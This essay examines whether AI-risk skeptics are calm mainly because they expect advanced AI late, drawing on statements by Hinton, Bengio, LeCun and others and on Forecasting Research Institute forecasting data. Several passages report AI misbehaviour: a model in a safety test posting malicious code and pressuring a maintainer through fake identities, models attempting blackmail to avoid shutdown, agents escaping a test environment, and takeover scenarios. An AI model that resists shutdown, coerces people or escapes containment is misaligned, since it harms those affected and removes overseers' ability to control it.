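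Of the people discussed here, Hofstadter said most directly that he had been calm because he thought advanced AI was far off. He even thought that machines taking over from people across several centuries "might be okay". But he mostly fears that something far more intelligent will eclipse humanity, which would happen even if the machines were perfectly obedient. He called it conceivable, but not clear, that they would destroy us. His view of the mind also changed, and he now suspected it was less complex than he had thought when he wrote his books. His case is therefore good evidence about how alarm changes when people's timelines change, but weaker evidence about their estimates of extinction risk.

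Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human ratings, became more alarmed in 2026. Semafor says he had long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. But he had never been a skeptic. Matuschak quotes an earlier remark that superintelligent AI was the most likely cause of his own death. In November 2026 he told the Toronto audience that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He cited a safety test in which Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code and used fake identities to pressure the software's maintainer. The test suggests both that AI is capable and that it is hard to control, so it doesn't separate the two factors any better than ChatGPT did for Bengio.

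### An estimate that fell while the date stayed close

Bengio became more hopeful without going back to a long timeline. In October 2025, Fortune reported that he predicted major risks from AI could appear within 5 to 10 years and considered even a 1% chance of extinction unacceptable. Three months later, he told Goldman that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year.

The reason was a design he calls Scientist AI, which his nonprofit, LawZero, is developing. Companies train today's leading models to achieve results such as pleasing a user or finishing a task, and Bengio thinks this can give a model hidden goals. A Scientist AI would only try to predict truthfully how the world works. It would have no goals of its own and would not try to persuade or please anybody. People could then use it to check the plans of AI agents, or build safer systems on top of it. By April 2026,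 according to Wiblin's introduction to an interview with him, Bengio believed he could extend the design into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees.

Bengio did not expect advanced AI any later than before, so he must have become more optimistic about controlling it. Concern that rose as timelines shortened can therefore fall again while they stay short. But he gave no new probability, so the size of the fall is unknown, and he still feared that people would misuse even a safe system.

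His hope also depends on timing. He told Goldman that the work could succeed "in a reasonable number of years", before AI became powerful enough for misalignment to cause terrible problems. Wiblin mentions critics who doubt that the approach is technically sound and think it may arrive too late because leading models are advancing so fast. Suppose the conditional risk is 2% if a Scientist AI is ready in time and 20% if it isn't. If the chance of its being ready is 40%, the conditional risk is 12.8%. If advanced AI came sooner and that chance fell to 10%, the conditional risk would rise to 18.2%.

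Hinton did not report a similar change. In his November lecture he said that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. By the end of 2026, the two agreed fairly closely about when superintelligence would arrive but disagreed about whether a technical solution was in sight.

### Why LeCun did not change

LeCun had worked on the same kind of neural networks as Hinton and Bengio for decades, had won the same prize and saw the same chatbots. In June 2023, he said that AI would undoubtedly surpass people, but that this would take years, if not decades (Mogg, *AI 'godfather' says fears of existential threat are overblown*). Bengio's range that summer was 5 to 20 years, so their forecasts overlapped. But LeCun thought even a superintelligent AI would stay under control. He said it would run in a data centre with an off switch, and he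 called the fear that it would take over "a projection of human nature on machines".

LeCun may have stayed calm because his calm had never depended on advanced AI being far off. The three men's views on control before 2023 fit this explanation. Hinton had been pessimistic since at least 2015 and Bengio had been unsure in 2019, while LeCun had argued confidently that engineers would build in safeguards. Shorter timelines should frighten someone who doubts that people can control advanced AI much more than someone who is sure they can.

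The other explanation is that LeCun saw the same evidence as Hinton and Bengio but did not accept that it meant advanced AI would arrive sooner. Bengio cut the lower end of his timeline from 20 years to 5 because GPT-4 seemed to reason, but a year later LeCun still thought LLMs could not really reason.

Hinton and LeCun also disagree about what can be learned from today's models about controlling AI. In the July 2025 discussion, according to Digital Watch, Hinton rejected LeCun's optimism and pointed out that LLMs had already tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down. LeCun can accept that such models are unsafe and still expect a different design to be controllable. Bengio now also hopes for a different design, but one without goals, whereas LeCun's machine would choose every action by how well it met an objective.

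A researcher who accepted an earlier date and still trusted people to keep control would make it easier to choose between the two explanations. Such researchers get less attention than Hinton and Bengio because reporters have little to write about when someone shortens their timeline and stays calm. Andrew Ng comes closest, since he became, if anything, more dismissive of extinction risk as his timeline shortened. His example makes it more believable that LeCun would also have stayed calm if he had accepted an earlier date, though Ng's 2023 forecast of 30 to 50 years is still much later than the dates that alarmed Hinton and Bengio.

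## What groups of skeptics forecast when the arrival date is fixed

Well-known skeptics have seldom given numerical estimates of the risk if human-level AI arrived soon. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, has collected such estimates from less famous skeptics. In 2022 it ran a tournament in which people forecast the risk of human extinction, and afterwards it asked them to estimate the risk assuming AGI would arrive by 2070. In 2023 it spent two months trying to find out why skeptical and worried forecasters disagreed.

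Most of these skeptics are superforecasters, not AI researchers, and their track records are for predicting events a year or two ahead. We can't tell from their answers what LeCun or Ng would say. But they gave numerical estimates of both the arrival date and the danger, so applying the formula takes much less guesswork.

### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried experts

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the two-month exercise in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They recruited 11 skeptics from the tournament, nine superforecasters and two experts, who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and argued well for that figure. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them, and the institute expected each to give a figure above 10%.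 Because the institute chose people who disagreed, the size of the gap between the groups doesn't show how divided other people are.

The exercise ran through April and May 2023, just after the release of GPT-4. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read, argued on a private forum and made forecasts. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other group. They had to summarise that person's view before looking for questions that might change either person's mind.

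The main forecast was the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined such a catastrophe narrowly, as either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion for at least a million years. A future in which AI ruled over billions of people would not count.

The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% over the eight weeks, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of that fall had little to do with the skeptics' arguments. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than they had expected.

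If the skeptics were calm because advanced AI was far off, they should have given it a small chance of arriving by 2100. They didn't. The median skeptic put the chance of "powerful AI" by then at 90%, and the median concerned participant put it at 88%. Powerful AI meant AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, which is close to human-level AI. Dividing each group's risk estimate by its chance of arrival gives the conditional risk:

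- skeptics: 0.12% / 0.90 = 0.13%
- concerned: 20% / 0.88 = 22.7%

The concerned group's overall estimate was 167 times the skeptics', and its conditional estimate was 170 times theirs. For this milestone, then, timing explains none of the gap, so the skeptics closely resemble Skeptic Y.

### Four centuries between two dates

Another of the institute's questions gave a very different result. It asked in what year, if ever, AI would displace humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future", with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never".

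Participants named only a year for displacement, so estimating its chance by 2100 requires an assumption about how the probability is spread over time. If the chance is the same every year, a median of 2450 implies about a 12% chance by 2100, and a median of 2045 implies about 91%. On a log scale, this 7.8-fold difference accounts for about 40% of the 167-fold gap in risk (log 7.8 / log 167).

But someone who expects people to keep control of very capable machines will name a late year for displacement, even if they expect those machines soon. Part of the 40% therefore reflects the skeptics' confidence in control rather than their beliefs about timing.

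In follow-up questions, Rosenberg and colleagues asked three skeptics why they expected a long wait between powerful AI and displacement. Like Brooks, they expected physical skill to lag behind cognitive skill, and like LeCun, they doubted that a system could learn enough from text. They also expected a "long tail" of important tasks that would still need people, as had happened with self-driving cars. Some thought people might build powerful AI but not use it widely, because it cost too much or society decided against it. The median probability of this happening by 2100 was 20% among skeptics and 4% in the concerned group.

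Timing was only one of the skeptics' six kinds of argument for a low risk. The others were that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, that the case for danger is theoretical, that nobody has shown AI would want to harm people, and that people can probably solve the control problem. These five would still apply if powerful AI arrived early, though people would have less time to solve the control problem.

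### News that would and wouldn't alarm them

The two groups also tested dozens of possible events, nearly all with a deadline of 2030. For each one, participants gave its probability and their estimate of the catastrophe risk if it happened. The institute calculated what they should then believe if it didn't. These are the skeptics' medians for some of the events:

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event | Risk by 2100 if it happens | Risk by 2100 if it doesn't |
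|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 20% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| AI reaches a set standard in programming | 70% | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| AI, unasked, writes and releases software that is better at writing AI | 2% | 0.21% | 0.10% |
| AI needs 100 times less computing power for the same result, within one month | 2% | 0.30% | 0.10% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
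| AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two separate events | 0.25% | 1.3% | 0.10% |

The first two events suggest that advanced AI is coming sooner, so they should worry anyone who was calm only because they thought it was far off. The skeptics hardly changed their estimates in response. Evidence that AI was escaping human control raised their estimates tenfold or more, as one would expect if they were calm because they thought humans would keep control. However, an AI that could evade shutdown would also be more advanced than they expected by 2030, so its early arrival may have contributed to the increase.

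The first question can now be tested against AI's mathematical results in 2026. Based on the skeptics' 2023 answers, those results should raise their median estimate by about 0.02 percentage points.

Among the questions with a 2030 deadline, the one about evading shutdown would narrow the gap between the groups most. It depended on findings by METR (then called ARC Evals), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. For the typical pair of one skeptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly 1 percentage point out of 22.7. Most of that would come from the concerned participant becoming less worried if METR found nothing by 2030. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, agents escaped a test environment, but the question also required them to acquire resources, copy themselves and avoid deactivation in the wild.

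### The next thousand years

Suppose a skeptic puts the risk of extinction at 0.1% by 2100 and 10% by 2300. They think nearly all the danger lies after 2100, so their low figure for this century depends on where the period ends. They can't also believe that advanced AI would be harmless whenever it came. One skeptic, whom the institute calls James, made a similar point in a call, saying his view would be "substantially different" if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century, because it would take time to build such an AI, more time for it to become misaligned, and longer still for it to kill everyone.

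The institute asked both groups about periods up to the year 3023, but for a much broader set of disasters than extinction. The set included AI halving the human population and AI making life so bad that people in the median country rate theirs below 4 out of 10. (In 2020 to 2022 the median country was Bolivia, at about 5.7.)

| When the first such disaster happens | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
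| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns may not add up to 100%. Over the whole period, the skeptics gave a 30% chance of disaster and the concerned group gave 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) led with this result, making the point that even some skeptics see "a real chance of a catastrophe in the next 1,000 years".

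The groups disagreed about more than timing, because they were mostly worried about different disasters. For the years before 2100, the institute asked about each disaster separately. The skeptics' medians for the three kinds of extinction add up to about 0.06%, and their medians for widespread misery add up to 6.5%. The concerned group's medians add up to 15.5% for extinction and 3% for misery. The skeptics' 30% may therefore include very little extinction, though the institute did not divide up the later periods the same way.

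The rise from 7.6% to 30% also needn't come from a late arrival, because a longer period gives disasters more time to happen even if the technology is there from the start. A constant risk of 7.6% every 77 years would add up to about 64% over 1,000 years, well above the skeptics' 30%. The annual rate shows more clearly how far off the skeptics thought the danger was. Their risk is about 0.10% a year before 2100, 0.12% in the following century and 0.02% after that, so they expected the century after 2100 to be the most dangerous, but only slightly. The concerned group's risk falls steeply after 2100, presumably because they thought AI's effects would be settled by then, whether good or bad.

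### The tournament's question about AGI by 2070

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is a more direct test. It involved 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, about 30 of whom made forecasts as AI experts. From June to October, they forecast many kinds of disaster, first alone and then in teams. They earned rewards for persuasive reasoning and for predicting one another's answers. The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT was released.

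In a survey after the tournament, the institute told participants to assume that AGI had arisen by 2070, and asked for the probability of human extinction by 2100 and by 2200. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or that transforms the world just as much. Participants also answered for "transformative AI", meaning that world output in some year is more than 15% above its previous peak. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, compares the answers with the same people's earlier forecasts:

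| Median estimate | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2100, given transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

Assuming that AGI arrives by 2070 raised both groups' risk estimates, because neither had been certain that it would. The superforecasters' estimate rose 4.4-fold and the experts' threefold, so the gap between them shrank from a factor of 8.9 to a factor of 6. On a log scale, 82% of the gap remains (log 6 / log 8.9), so agreeing on the date would remove about 18% of the disagreement. Assuming transformative AI instead leaves a factor of 3, so timing explains about half of the disagreement (1 − log 3 / log 8.9).

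If both groups agreed that AGI will arrive by 2070, the gap between their estimates would widen from about 1.8 percentage points to 5, because the experts' estimate, which is already larger, would rise by more.

According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. Multiplying this by their conditional estimate of 1% gives 0.13%, so more than half of their overall 0.225% came from futures with early AGI. Even if all of it had, their conditional estimate could have been no higher than 0.225 / 0.13, or 1.7%. The experts' overall estimate of 2% and conditional estimate of 6% imply that they gave AGI by 2070 a chance of at most 2 / 6, or 33%. That is 2.6 times the superforecasters' 13%, whereas the experts' conditional estimate was six times as high. By this calculation, timing accounts for at most a third of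 the difference in the risk from early AGI. The results are approximate because a group's median forecasts need not combine the way one person's would.

The superforecasters thus combined Skeptic X's late date with a conditional risk even lower than Skeptic Y's. They gave a low estimate partly because they thought AGI was unlikely by 2070, but they would still put the risk at 1% if they assumed it would arrive by then.

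Both forecasts are conditional on AGI arriving by 2070, so extending the period from 2100 to 2200 can't raise the risk by giving AGI more time to arrive. The superforecasters' estimate still tripled, from 1% to 3%, while the experts' hardly changed. The experts apparently expected most of the danger within a few decades of AGI. The superforecasters expected the danger to develop slowly, perhaps because they thought AI would take a long time to spread or gain power.

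These results have a serious flaw because the original forecast was about extinction caused by AI, while the follow-up question mentioned only "human extinction", which could include nuclear war or a plague. Superforecasters in the tournament had put the risk of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1%, the same figure they later gave on the assumption of AGI. Some of the apparent effect of the date may have come from the change in wording.

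The share of the gap that timing explains depends on the size of the other risks. The superforecasters' medians for biological, nuclear and natural extinction add up to 0.09%. Subtracting that from both groups' conditional estimates leaves them a factor of about 6.5 apart, and timing's share falls from 18% to 14%. But the superforecasters' estimate for extinction from all causes was 1%, which is 0.62 points more than their estimate for AI alone. Subtracting 0.62 points from both groups' conditional estimates leaves 0.38% and 5.38%, a factor of 14. That is wider than the gap without a fixed date, so timing would explain none of the original gap.

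### A range of estimates

The 2023 exercise used the same milestone, 15% growth in world output by 2070, but its risk question was about catastrophe caused by AI. The skeptics gave such growth a 2% chance and the concerned group 43%, and the two groups' forecasts did not overlap. Assuming that the growth happened raised the skeptics' median risk estimate to 0.5% and left the concerned group's almost unchanged at 26%.

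| Milestone | Gap in overall risk | Gap with the milestone fixed | Share that timing explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by 2100 (2023 exercise) | 167 times | 170 times | None |
| AGI by 2070 (2022 tournament) | 8.9 times | 6 times | 18%, or less after allowing for other causes |
| 15% growth by 2070 (2023 exercise) | 250 times | 52 times | 28% |
| 15% growth by 2070 (2022 tournament) | 8.9 times | 3 times | 50% |

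The growth figures probably overstate the effect of timing, because such growth also suggests that people have kept control of AI so far, which can lower worried people's estimates regardless of the date. The rules for the 2023 question excluded anything produced by AI outside human control. One concerned participant, Stella, reasoned that the growth would mean people had learned to control very powerful systems, and cut her estimate to 1%. Another, Vincent, took it as a sign of dangerous capabilities and went up to 60%. Six of the 11 concerned participants thought the growth would lower the risk, and five thought it would raise it.

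Timing explains less than a fifth of the disagreement on the AGI question, which is the closest to the question about human-level AI. Even by the highest estimate, timing explains only half of the disagreement.

### Whether reading the arguments makes a difference

Field's survey did not fix an arrival date, so it can't show how much of the disagreement about risk comes from disagreement about timelines. But it found that the least concerned respondents knew the least about AI safety, so another possibility is that skeptics are calm because they don't know the arguments.

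The 2023 exercise comes close to testing whether skeptics are unconcerned because they don't know the arguments. The skeptics read a long series of essays on why AI might make this century decisive, and most attended three sessions with specialists, including one from Google DeepMind. By the end they could state the other side's case in much the same terms as its supporters. Their median estimate rose by only 0.02 percentage points, so unfamiliarity with that case can't explain their lack of concern.

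Some of Field's respondents might still worry more if they read the arguments. But their views could also explain why they haven't read them, because a person who regards AI as a tool has little reason to read about machines that seek power. One survey isn't enough to separate these explanations.

The 2023 skeptics doubted that instrumental convergence describes real systems. They accepted that it was possible but wanted to see it happen. Even four published demonstrations in different fields would have raised their median estimate only to 0.15%. One of them wrote, "To me this just means AI will not be trusted to be agentic." Like LeCun, he was relying on people to respond sensibly.

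Some of the 2023 skeptics also expected AI to remain more like a tool than an agent, as did Field's less worried cluster. The 2023 skeptics gave a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100, so people can hold this view without expecting advanced AI to be far off.

Rosenberg and colleagues attributed much of the dispute to a difference in worldview. The skeptics started from the assumption that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the many species that died out after humans arrived, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* objected that this is a worldview only if they reason the same way about other subjects. If they do it only for AI, the reader argued, they may be defending an idea they are attached to.

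Skeptics who believe that change is generally slow could, for that reason, both expect advanced AI to arrive late and think it will pose little risk once it arrives, just as LeCun's opinion of LLMs leads him to both views. If so, asking them to assume a different arrival date would not by itself change that belief.

### Small samples and tiny probabilities

Only 21 to 23 AI experts answered the tournament's follow-up questions, and the 2023 groups had 11 members each, so replacing a few participants could have changed any of the medians.

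Selection can also create a link between AGI timelines and risk estimates. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* pointed out that people who think AGI is very far away are less likely to go into AI safety. A researcher who compared safety leaders with everyone else would find short timelines and high risk estimates together, even if neither belief had caused the other.

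People also find conditional forecasts difficult. The concerned participants first spent about 10 minutes considering a scenario in which AI kills growing numbers of people in two separate events, and their median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe in that scenario was 37%. When they later spent about an hour on it, the median was 17%, lower than their estimate without any such events.

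Very small probabilities are even harder to forecast, and they matter a great deal on a log scale. One skeptic's first forecast was recorded as 0.0000001%, or one in a billion. The skeptic later said this was a typing error, described the figure as "one in ten million", and changed it to one in a million. Another raised an estimate a hundredfold in two steps and admitted that the second step had "very little in the way of logic" behind it. At the end of the exercise, the gap between the groups was 167-fold using medians and 52-fold using averages.

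The forecasts are also old. In 2022 the superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts expected it in 2030, but models reached that standard in 2025. The superforecasters' dates depended on the wording, too. They gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070, but in another part of the tournament they gave "advanced AI" a 50% chance of arriving by 2060.

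Newer data could show whether their view of the risk has changed along with their timelines. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public over three years. In the eighth round, covered in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, it asked when AGI would arrive. In the ninth, covered in its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it asked for the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, first from any source and then directly from AI. Asking for both figures avoids the flaw in the 2022 survey, although the 10% threshold is far short of extinction.

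Question wording remains a problem. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey* argues that one question made people choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 with no way to reject all three. According to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it revised its report after readers objected to the framing of a question.

Researchers can compare new answers with what the 2022 answers imply. If the superforecasters had raised their estimated chance of AGI by 2070 from 13% to 90% and changed nothing else, their estimated chance of extinction by 2100 would have risen from 0.225% to about 0.9%. A much larger rise would mean they had also become less confident that people could control AI or survive it.
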